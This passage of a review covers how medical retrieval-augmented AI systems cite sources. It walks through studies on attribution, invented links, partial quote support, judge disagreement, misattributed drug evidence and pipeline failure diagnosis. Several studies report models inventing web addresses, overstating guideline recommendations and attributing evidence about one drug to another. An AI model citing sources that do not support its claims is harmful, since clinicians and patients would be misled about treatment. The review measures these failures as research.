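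The model already computes these weights, so ClinTrace needs no extra runs. Its citations scored over 92% on F1 for radiology summaries and 88% for summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. F1 combines the share of citations that were right with the share of the right citations that the system found. The groundedness score was less dependable. Its AUROC for separating supported from unsupported sentences, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.77 for a model trained on medical data but only 0.59 for a general-purpose model. With the medical model, withholding the least grounded fifth of the output raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%.

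Summaries are an easier case than questions about drugs, because a patient's symptoms are in the conversation and the model can't have learned them in training. The F1 figures also measure whether ClinTrace found the sentences that support a statement, not whether those sentences caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did compare attention with the effects of actually removing text, and attention performed almost as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on the other.

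van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, went further and changed the internal numbers to see which ones control citing. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. Each question ran once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

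The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If a value from the run with the relevant document makes the model cite the unrelated one, that value helps control citing. They measured this by how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence, and scored each change as

score = (patched − unrelated) ÷ (relevant − unrelated)

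where each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 0 means that the change had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the citing behavior.

They found no single component that decides when to cite. Many attention heads and other components contribute. Citing is easier to disrupt than to induce. Corrupting one head removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

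Much of the process depends on matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects how the model represents "Uganda" in the question. Changing the representation in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. The position where the model writes the answer mattered less than the researchers expected. It should have been among the most important if citing depended on taking the answer from the document. They conclude that the decision to cite may be computed in parallel with the answer rather than derived from it.

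For metformin, this would mean that a label could be cited just because it and the question both name the drug, whichever label the answer came from. But the design probably favored this result. The unrelated documents had the same sentence structure and stated the same kind of fact about something else, so the name was the main clue to which document was relevant. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test.

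The study also covers only one small model, mostly with one document at a time. The researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how far the two processes overlap. When they strengthened the same components on 6,808 questions that needed several documents, the share with exactly the right citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components seem to have some influence there, but the model still almost always failed. Larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may work differently.

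### When retrieval changes the answer

A simpler test than any of these is to remove all the evidence and compare the answers. Gonehal, Wen and Novey did this in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* with summaries of 119 lung cancer cases. Their index is the fraction of a model's unsupported claims that disappears when the model receives the evidence. It ranged from 0.336 to 0.984 across four models, although the share of claims that were supported when the models had the evidence varied only from 81.9% to 93.2%. A low index can mean that a model repeats what it would have written without the evidence, but one model had a low index for the better reason that it tended to decline to answer when it had no evidence.

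For medical exam questions, adding a source often changes little. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave four OpenAI models access to PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. In one version, the software added related triples to the prompt. In another, a language model wrote database queries and could correct any that failed. They also tested the models on invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have seen in training.

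| Model | MedQA alone | MedQA with graph queries | Invented facts alone | Invented facts with graph queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

None of the differences on MedQA was significant, although 82% of the queries returned something. On facts outside the training data, the gains were 68 to 79 points across this test and another that mixed invented facts with textbook ones. The researchers conclude that the models had already learned the public facts. With only 150 to 200 MedQA questions per model, the study could have missed a gain of a few points. The questions about invented facts were also easy in that a single lookup could find each answer.

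Mandarapu and Kunkunuru make the graph database used in the study, so they had an interest in a positive result, but they reported a negative one on the public data. Their results also don't show that a graph gives more accurate answers than text. In a separate test on 80 questions about new facts, a model that read the source text scored 100% too.

Models can sometimes answer correctly about facts newer than their training data. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. The models still chose the right drug for a given condition about 84% of the time, largely because drug names contain clues. For example, drugs whose names end in "-penem" belong to a family of antibiotics. A correct answer about a new drug may therefore come from its name instead of the cited approval notice.

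A comparison involving commercial tools is more disputed. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools that clinicians use to look up medical evidence. A later version in *Nature Medicine* (2026) reached the same conclusion with newer models. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru summarize that version as finding the clinical tools no better than a search engine's AI overview.

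The comparison is weak evidence about retrieval itself, because the tools and the general models differ in more than whether they search. A clinical tool that runs on a weaker model could score lower even if its retrieval helps. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, peer reviewers also objected that general models train on the answers to the benchmark questions, which biases the comparison in those models' favor. If they are right, the general models' high scores partly reflect memory. One reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) accepted that the basic observation might be right but found "fundamental flaws" in the design. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction and alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest.

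Sometimes retrieval fails to help because the model can't make good use of what it receives. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android phone. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the top three to a small model. The search worked nearly as well as cloud-based systems, but on average the passages didn't improve the small model's answers, and they made those of larger models worse. Answers were specific and useful when the collection had the right passage but became vague when it didn't, so an unchanged average score doesn't prove that the model ignored its sources. The evidence comes from benchmarks scored by language models, because a planned field test didn't take place. Experts in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* also found that retrieval could make answers less factual.

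The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from a test based on a German guideline on mouth cancer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions with and without passages from the guideline. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without information about which ones had used retrieval.

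| Model | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) | Answers with hallucinations, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points, though gains weren't significant for the two strongest models, which had less room to improve. False or invented statements became much rarer in all five models. A multiple-choice test such as MedQA could miss this benefit because it scores only the chosen option, not the details of an explanation.

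The measured size of the effect may be unreliable. Human experts could tell which answers had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, so their ratings weren't blind, and the automated judge, which agreed closely with them, may share their bias. The scoring also changed between rounds. In an earlier round, experts found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, compared with the judge's 36%. And the correct answers came from the same guideline that the models could search. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about how strongly the guideline recommends something or how good the evidence is, details that a model is less likely to remember than the treatment itself. The German results are therefore compatible with Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's explanation if the models knew the general medicine but not the guideline's exact wording and grades.

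### Citations for facts the model already knows

When a model already knows a fact, a citation is weak evidence of where its answer came from. In the test that mixed invented and textbook facts, no model scored above 32.5% on the invented facts without the graph, and all scored 100% with it. The graph must therefore account for at least two-thirds of those correct answers. On the textbook facts, the models scored 100% both with and without the graph. They may have used every record or none, and correct citations wouldn't show which.

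Metformin's old and current kidney limits are probably both textbook facts that the model could have memorized, so a citation to either drug label is weak evidence that the answer came from that label. A citation to a hospital's unpublished protocol is stronger evidence that the answer came from the cited source, especially if the answer repeats a figure the model couldn't have guessed.

An editor can test whether an answer came from the retrieved source by changing a passage instead of removing it. Wallat and colleagues propose that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, either the answer or the way the model reaches it should change, though they didn't test this. In a test copy of the collection, the editor could raise the creatinine limit for men from 1.5 to 1.9 in both old labels. If the model followed the labels, it would no longer answer that a man with a creatinine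 of 1.6 must not take metformin. If it still gave that answer, the likely cause would be its memory or another passage with the old limit.

A changed answer would show the editor that correcting the labels can correct the answer. It wouldn't prove that the model had used the labels originally, because the model might rely on its memory when the labels agree with it and follow the labels when they don't.

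## Whether the cited source supports the claim

Checking whether the cited source supports a claim requires only the answer and the source, so a doctor can do it for a single answer and software can do it for thousands. To test whether the model used the source, researchers usually have to run the model again, often many times.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a RAG system gives the doctor in the metformin case a correct answer in one sentence, with one citation. The man's eGFR of 49 does not rule out metformin, but he needs an eGFR test at least once a year and must stop the drug before a scan with contrast dye. A full check has five steps:

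1. Split the answer into claims. This sentence contains three, and the source might support only two of them. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, have a language model write each claim as a triple and keep any negation or condition in the relation, as in "is not recommended for". Losing the "not" would create a claim that the answer never made.
2. Pair each claim with its citation. This is harder when one citation follows several sentences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, credited each citation only to the nearest claim before it. By that rule, GPT-4.1 mini cited a source for 49.6% of its claims. The figure rises to 86.3% if a citation can cover up to five claims, because this model tends to put its citations at the end.
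3. Confirm that the source exists.
4. Find the relevant words in it. A link to a whole guideline leaves this work to the reader.
5. Judge whether those words entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts them must also accept the claim. Researchers call this task natural language inference and usually give it to a language model, known as the judge.

Support is full if the source backs every point of the claim, partial if it backs some points but not all, and absent if it backs none. Many checkers also record contradictions. Here are four claims set against a source that states only that metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30:

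| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A patient with an eGFR of 25 must not take metformin. | Full |
| A patient with an eGFR of 25 must not take metformin, and other patients need a yearly eGFR test. | Partial |
| Patients who take metformin need a yearly eGFR test. | Absent |
| A patient with an eGFR of 25 can take metformin. | Contradicted |

The score depends on how much text counts as one claim. If a source supports only half of a sentence, a checker that splits the sentence into two claims would report one as supported and one as unsupported, while a checker that keeps the sentence whole would report no fully supported claims. Percentages from studies that split answers differently are therefore hard to compare.

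An answer can pass all five steps and still be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim and whether it suits the user's situation, which includes being current. The old Glucophage label fails only because it isn't current. An answer can also be right when its source doesn't support it. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* examined models' judgments about whether flaws in a trial could have biased its results. The documents supported only about 60% to 65% of the judgments, but some unsupported judgments matched the decisions of human reviewers.

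### Links to pages that may never have existed

A RAG system with a fixed collection can prevent invented sources by accepting only citations to passages in its own log. Systems that search the web and write out addresses can more easily get a citation wrong. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that commercial systems cited. When a link failed, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted the page as real but now offline if the archive had a copy, and counted the link as invented if it didn't.

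Across ten systems, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links were invented by this definition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate and averaged 113 links per question. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports don't necessarily have a high rate of invented links. For four other OpenAI models, none of the failed links had a saved copy, which suggests that the models wrote the addresses without retrieving the pages.

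In a separate test with questions from 32 fields, medicine had some of the highest rates of failed links. For either reason, 17.4% of medical links failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rao and colleagues describe their counts of invented links as lower bounds, but the counts could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. This doesn't affect the overall failure rates, which include both kinds of failure.

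Dead links are relatively easy to fix. When the same three models could run a link checker while they answered, fewer than 1% of their links were confirmed failures. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker couldn't tell whether another 10% to 20% of links worked, often because a website blocked it, but when the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, most worked or at least existed. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and the study didn't test for this.

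### Real sources that don't back the answer

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup to test whether cited sources support a model's claims. Four of the researchers explain how an earlier version works in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The program generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles in UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. A model answers with sources, the program splits the answer into statements, and GPT-4 checks each statement against the sources. A statement counts as supported if any source in the same response backs it. This rule is generous, because a reader who opens only the nearest citation may find no support for the statement there.

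The published study covers seven models and 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. These numbers suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half of the responses were.

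Two examples from the earlier version show how a source can seem relevant without supporting the claim. In one, a model stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded that the evidence didn't support this. In the other, an answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it.

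GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Support was weakest for the Reddit questions, where the cited sources fully supported only 30% of the answers from GPT-4 with retrieval. Patients who ask in their own words may therefore get the least reliable citations. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones are much better at citing relevant sources.

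### Exact quotes that leave out part of the claim

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can quote the relevant words so that readers don't have to search for them. They used four US guidelines, on high blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026), diabetes (2026) and preventing heart disease (2019). A language model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: one factual, one about a specific patient and one about how to discuss the topic with a patient.

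All 14 models in the study received the same guideline sections for each question, so differences in search couldn't affect the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose these sections from short summaries, a method that found the section the question was based on about 92% of the time. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with a section identifier and a short, exact quote.

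Every sentence that made a clinical claim then went through a series of checks the researchers call a funnel. Software checked whether the claim had a citation and whether the quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and an ellipsis. DeepSeek V4 Flash, now acting as the judge, was given only the question, the claim and its quotes, and assessed how much of the claim the quotes supported. If a quote left out some of the claim's details, the judge searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence.

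The columns give the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage:

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
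| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
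| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The three lowest-scoring models often failed to cite or to copy accurately. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes, for example, passed the check for exact wording. The other eleven models quoted well and lost points mostly because their quotes didn't cover the whole claim.

Claude Opus 5 had one of the largest gaps between quoting a source exactly and fully supporting the claim. It made 658 claims and gave an exact quote for 645 of them (98.0%), but the quotes fully supported only 244 (37.1%). Of the other 401 claims with quotes, 399 had partial support. In one answer, the model wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote was accurate and included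 the dose and purpose, but not the starting week, so a doctor would have to open the guideline to check when treatment should begin.

Long claims explain some of the gap, because each added detail needs evidence. About 52% of Opus 5's claims with a quote had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But the gap remained among claims of fewer than 25 words, where the quotes fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's. The instructions also mattered, since they asked for a "short" quote. When the researchers instead asked for a quote that supported every point, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini.

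The second search raised Opus 5's figure to 85.1% because most of the missing evidence was in sections the model had already received. The judge looked for evidence for 345 partially supported claims and found a passage for 316. Adding these to the original 244 gives 560 of 658. The search couldn't repair claims that went beyond the guideline, such as those that turned "should" into "must". Opus 5 overstated the strength of a recommendation in 40 claims.

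The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%. Software confirmed that each new passage appeared in the guideline, but nobody checked again whether the old and new quotes together supported the full claim. Finding a passage afterwards also doesn't show that the model had used it, a separate question called citation faithfulness. The 37.1% is the lowest of three runs, and the other two were 43.4% and 43.2%. The questions were also favorable to the models, because each one was based on a passage in the same four guidelines.

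### When the judge gets it wrong

These percentages depend on the judge. Two of Zhang and colleagues labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotes by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 91.4% and 88.6%. But a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for only 29.6% of Opus 5's quoted claims, compared with 37.8% for the original judge. (The 37.8% leaves out claims without an exact quote.)

Ji and colleagues found much more disagreement on questions from patients. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 96.2% of claims from a set of research questions, but on only 32.1% of claims from Reddit's r/AskDocs. SourceCheckup's low scores on Reddit questions may therefore partly reflect how hard those answers are to judge.

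Claims about cause and effect are also difficult to check. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if clinical evidence justified a causal claim. In one case, 8 of 20 wounds had healed over by day 14, with no comparison group to show whether they would have healed anyway. The models averaged 49% accuracy, although all but one scored at least 95% on questions about the knowledge needed to judge the claims. A model judge with this weakness could accept a study that found only an association as evidence that a drug works.

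Some studies use a small model, which is much cheaper to run than a large judge model, to give each sentence an entailment score from 0 to 1. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested such scores on 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial for doctors, patients and insurers. The scoring model compared each sentence with the trial record, and Williams averaged the sentence scores for each summary.

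One person also rated 51 summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Claims that went beyond the trial record were the most common problem, with an average rating of 1.55. For example, a summary might add a plausible, medically sound explanation of how the drug works that appears nowhere in the record. The entailment scores had almost no correlation with the ratings for this problem (r = −0.058) and a modest correlation with the overall ratings (r = 0.304). Williams argues that a sentence with such an addition can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict anything.

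By definition, a source can't entail a statement it doesn't mention, so the scoring model is at fault rather than the idea of entailment. Averaging may add to the problem, because a summary with nine sentences that score 0.9 and an invented one that scores 0.05 still averages 0.815. With only 51 summaries, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, so the scores could be weakly useful.

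Williams used the same scores to measure whether retrieval helped. Adding PubMed abstracts, selected partly with a knowledge graph, raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. The increase was statistically significant but tiny, and it shows little about whether the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

A claim can closely match a real source and still mislead because the source is about something else. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied answers that present evidence about one drug or disease as if it were about another.

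In a hypothetical example, a doctor asks whether metformin was ever withdrawn over safety concerns. The search returns a passage about the withdrawal of phenformin, an older related drug. The system answers, "Yes, the drug left the US market in 1977," and cites the passage. An ordinary check can pass this answer because the source is real, the date is correct, and the claim agrees with the passage when read without the question. If the answer had named metformin, a careful judge should have rejected it, but a judge can overlook one wrong name when everything else matches. The defibrillator answer in SourceCheckup contained a similar error, applying evidence about one type of device to another.

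Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models under conditions designed to make them attach clinical evidence to the wrong drug or disease. In the hardest conditions, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87%. Further training on medical text didn't prevent the error, and rates among models with that training reached 86.7%. When the researchers removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs or diseases from the documents, the models stopped making this error but made up evidence instead.

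The error is less common in ordinary use. In a deployed RAG system, the researchers found it in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, likely because fewer documents about new drugs exist, so the search returns more passages about older, related ones.

An entity check tests for this error by comparing the drug or disease in the question with the one in the cited evidence. It has to accept different names for the same thing. If the question is about metformin, evidence about Glucophage, a brand name for metformin, should pass, while evidence about phenformin, a different drug, should fail. Comparing identifiers is more reliable than comparing names.

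Caruzzo and colleagues' check found 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real errors. If it performed equally well on 1,000 answers with an error rate of 7.8%, it would catch 77 of the 78 errors and flag about two correct answers. The researchers report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) had already used a similar one for a different task, extracting biomedical data from papers. It accepts an entry only if the named molecule, or a recognized synonym such as acetylsalicylic acid for aspirin, is the subject of the claim.

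### Adding a knowledge graph to the text check

MedRAGChecker compares each claim with a knowledge graph of medical facts as well as with the retrieved passages. This could help when a passage contains the right words but the text check misses a warning. Ji and colleagues give the example of a claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved text says that aspirin reduces fever, but warns against it because of Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness. The text check focuses on the first part and gives the claim a score of 0.93. The knowledge graph links aspirin to Reye's syndrome, which it links to children and viral infections. This lowers the combined score to 0.20, and the system rejects the claim.

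To produce the graph score, the system matches the names in a claim to entries in the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, a public collection of biomedical triples. Every entity and relation in the graph has a vector, trained so that in a true triple the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands close to the object's. The score for a triple is

plausibility = σ(−‖subject + relation − object‖)

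The double bars give the distance between the two points, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because a distance is never negative, this score can't exceed 0.5, even for a perfect match. The system averages it with a measure of how closely the names match, giving each an adjustable weight, and the researchers found that rescaling the result made the final verdicts more stable. The system then combines the text and graph scores:

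combined score = σ[β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score)]

Here β sets the weight of the text, and the logit is the inverse of σ. With equal weights, a text score of 0.93 and a graph score of 0.10 give 0.55, so the graph can turn a confident verdict into an uncertain one. The aspirin example only illustrates the idea, because it gives the graph a score of −0.70, which this formula can't accept.

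Ji and colleagues tested whether the graph helped by having people review safety-related claims where adding the graph had changed the system's decision. The system's agreement with the reviewers rose from 63.4% to 69.8%. They also report that the graph corrected 31% of these decisions. If so, it must have changed about 25% of them from right to wrong, because the net gain was 6.4 points.

Adding the graph can also change how safe a model appears, even though its answers stay the same. With GPT-4.1 as the text judge, the share of claims marked as contradicted fell from 21.8% to 18.6% for one medical model and rose from 20.6% to 33.2% for another.

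The graph can help only with claims that the system can match to it. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the system found both of a claim's entities in the graph for between 4% and 88% of claims. It matches names by their spelling, so paraphrases and negations can make it fail. When it finds no match, it uses the text score alone. The graph dates from 2020, so claims about drugs developed since then are among the least likely to get a second check, and Caruzzo and colleagues found more misattributed evidence for those drugs.

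## Finding the stage at which a text pipeline failed

A citation check can show that the answer about metformin relies on an outdated label, but not why the system used that label instead of the current one. To prevent similar errors, a developer has to find the stage that failed. Each stage works on the previous one's output, so the developer should check them in the order they ran.

### Five questions to ask in order

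| Question | What the system must have saved |
|---|---|
| Was the correct fact in the collection? | The passages as they stood when the doctor asked, with each document's version and date |
| Was it in the top-k? | The query that went to the search, the ranked results well beyond the top-k, and the full prompt |
| Did the model use it? | The model's version and settings, so that the developer can rerun the prompt with passages removed or changed |
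| Did the answer state it correctly? | The complete answer and any calculations the model wrote on the way |
| Did the citation lead to a source that supports it? | The identifier behind each citation and the passage's text at the time |

In the metformin search described earlier, the current label was in the collection but ranked third. Because k was 2, the model never received it, so the search is the earliest stage that failed. The citation passes the last check because the old label supports the answer.

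After finding that the search missed the current label, the developer should add the label to the prompt and run the model again. If the answer is now correct, better search would have prevented the error. If the model still answers "contraindicated", it is also misreading the label or relying on its memory, and better search alone won't help.

The developer could fix even the search failure in two ways, either by changing the ranking to put the current label first or by removing the two old labels from the collection, which would have the same effect. Whether this was a search error or a collection error depends partly on which fix the developer chooses.

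Cutting a document into passages can lose text, so a fact can be missing from the collection even when the document that contains it was included. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut Wikipedia paragraphs into non-overlapping passages and discarded very short leftovers. With 80-token passages, the answers to 23 of 500 questions were lost before any search took place, compared with 3 when passages were 140 tokens long.

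The log also needs the full prompt, because software may drop or shorten passages to fit a length limit. When Muthyam raised the number of retrieved passages (k) from 2 to 5, the share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, and the share for which the text prepared for the model contained the answer rose from 69.9% to 79.6%. Yet the share of exactly correct answers fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. A log of only the search results would have made the change look like an improvement. The model was small and old, and its input was limited to 512 tokens, so a current model would probably handle five passages better.

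### Schemes that label each error

Several research groups have automated parts of this procedure. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, assign each wrong answer a single label, using the first of these checks that applies:

1. The question had no answer in the collection, but the system gave one anyway.
2. The output was in the wrong format.
3. Less than 70% of the necessary evidence was among the passages that the search passed to the reranker.
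4. Less than 70% of it was in the final prompt.
5. All of it was in the prompt, but the answer was still wrong.
6. In the remaining cases, a language model decides whether the answer was incomplete or at the wrong level of detail. It can also label the cause unknown.

The labels can show differences that an accuracy score doesn't. An expert using the program compared overlapping passages with non-overlapping ones and found nearly the same accuracy. Without overlap, the search missed the evidence less often, but more of what it found ranked too low to reach the prompt, which suggested adding a reranker. The program also lets developers test a label by removing a suspect passage and generating the answer again.

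The 70% threshold can attribute a failure to the wrong stage. Suppose a full answer about metformin needs four sentences from the current drug label, and the prompt contains all of them except the one with the kidney limit. The search passes with 75%, although it missed the fact that decides the case. The language model must then choose among categories that describe the answer's form. The checks also require a list of the sentences that count as evidence. Tian and colleagues used a set of news questions that came with such a list, but for a new question from a doctor, someone would have to find the sentences first.

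*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 types of error across four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Several types can occur in the same answer. By design, the classification excludes faults in the document collection, such as an outdated label.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide which stage failed. A user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the search missed it. The researchers blame the step of cutting the document into passages, which separated this one from the country's name. But the failure could also be attributed to the search, and a developer could fix it at either stage, for example by adding the document's title to each passage.

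The researchers labeled 377 errors by hand, and their automatic classifier chose the same stage for 57.8% of them and the same error type for 40.3%. It attributed 40 of the 161 errors that the researchers had traced to the search to the model instead. The classifier's totals were still useful because they suggested that document cutting and search were major problems. The researchers then cut documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, and errors on the English test questions fell from 832 to 534.

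Errors that the classifier attributed to the model rose from 272 to 288. Some questions may have had two problems, and a single label would have hidden the second until the first was fixed.

Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, designed their scheme for medicine. It asks whether the search found the answer and whether a language model judges that the response follows the retrieved text. They tested it on 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care:

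| | Response follows the retrieved text | Response doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the answer | "Effective use": 49.2% | "Information blindness": 8.5% |
| Search missed the answer | "Lucky guess": 33.9% | "Correct rejection": about 8.5% |

The category names can mislead because neither of the two checks tests whether the response is correct. In the metformin case, the search missed the current rule and the response closely followed the old label. RAG-X would classify this as a lucky guess, although the answer was wrong and the model may not have guessed. The 33.9% therefore isn't the share of correct answers without evidence. Overall accuracy was 71%, or about 42 correct answers, and the search found the answer for 34 questions, so by the study's measures, at least 8 correct answers were given without the search having found the answer.

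### What 18 medical experts found at each stage

Automatic labels take little effort to produce but are unreliable, so Kim, Sohn and colleagues had medical experts check every stage for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025). The 18 experts made 80,502 annotations on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. The search used the medical encoder MedCPT and returned 16 passages per question from PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks.

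The experts started from 1,925 statements that the correct answers had to contain. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements. They then matched the models' references to the retrieved passages and checked the answers for errors and omissions.

| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Relevant passages in the top 16 | 22% | Same search |
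| Search | Questions with no relevant passage | 31% | Same search |
| Search | Essential statements that the passages supported | 33% | Same search |
| Selection | Precision: cited passages that were relevant | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Selection | Recall: relevant passages that the model cited | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Answer | Answers without any factual error, without → with retrieval | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
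| Answer | Change in the share of correct statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answer | Change in the share of essential statements included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

The search returned no relevant passage for 37% of exam questions and 25% of patients' questions. The researchers attribute the difference to the long case histories in exam questions, which add many details unrelated to the answer.

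Both models' precision was above the roughly 22% that citing passages at random would give, so they could partly tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The selection figures measure what the models cited, which may differ from what they used.

It is harder to tell which stage caused the fall in factual accuracy. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were correct, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. Irrelevant passages seem to have misled the smaller model more, but questions with few relevant passages may also be harder to answer.

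Comparing the same statements with and without retrieval gives better evidence of harm. Of the essential statements that none of the passages supported, Llama included 51.3% when it answered alone and 44.8% when it had the passages. The irrelevant text apparently led the model to leave out statements it would otherwise have included.

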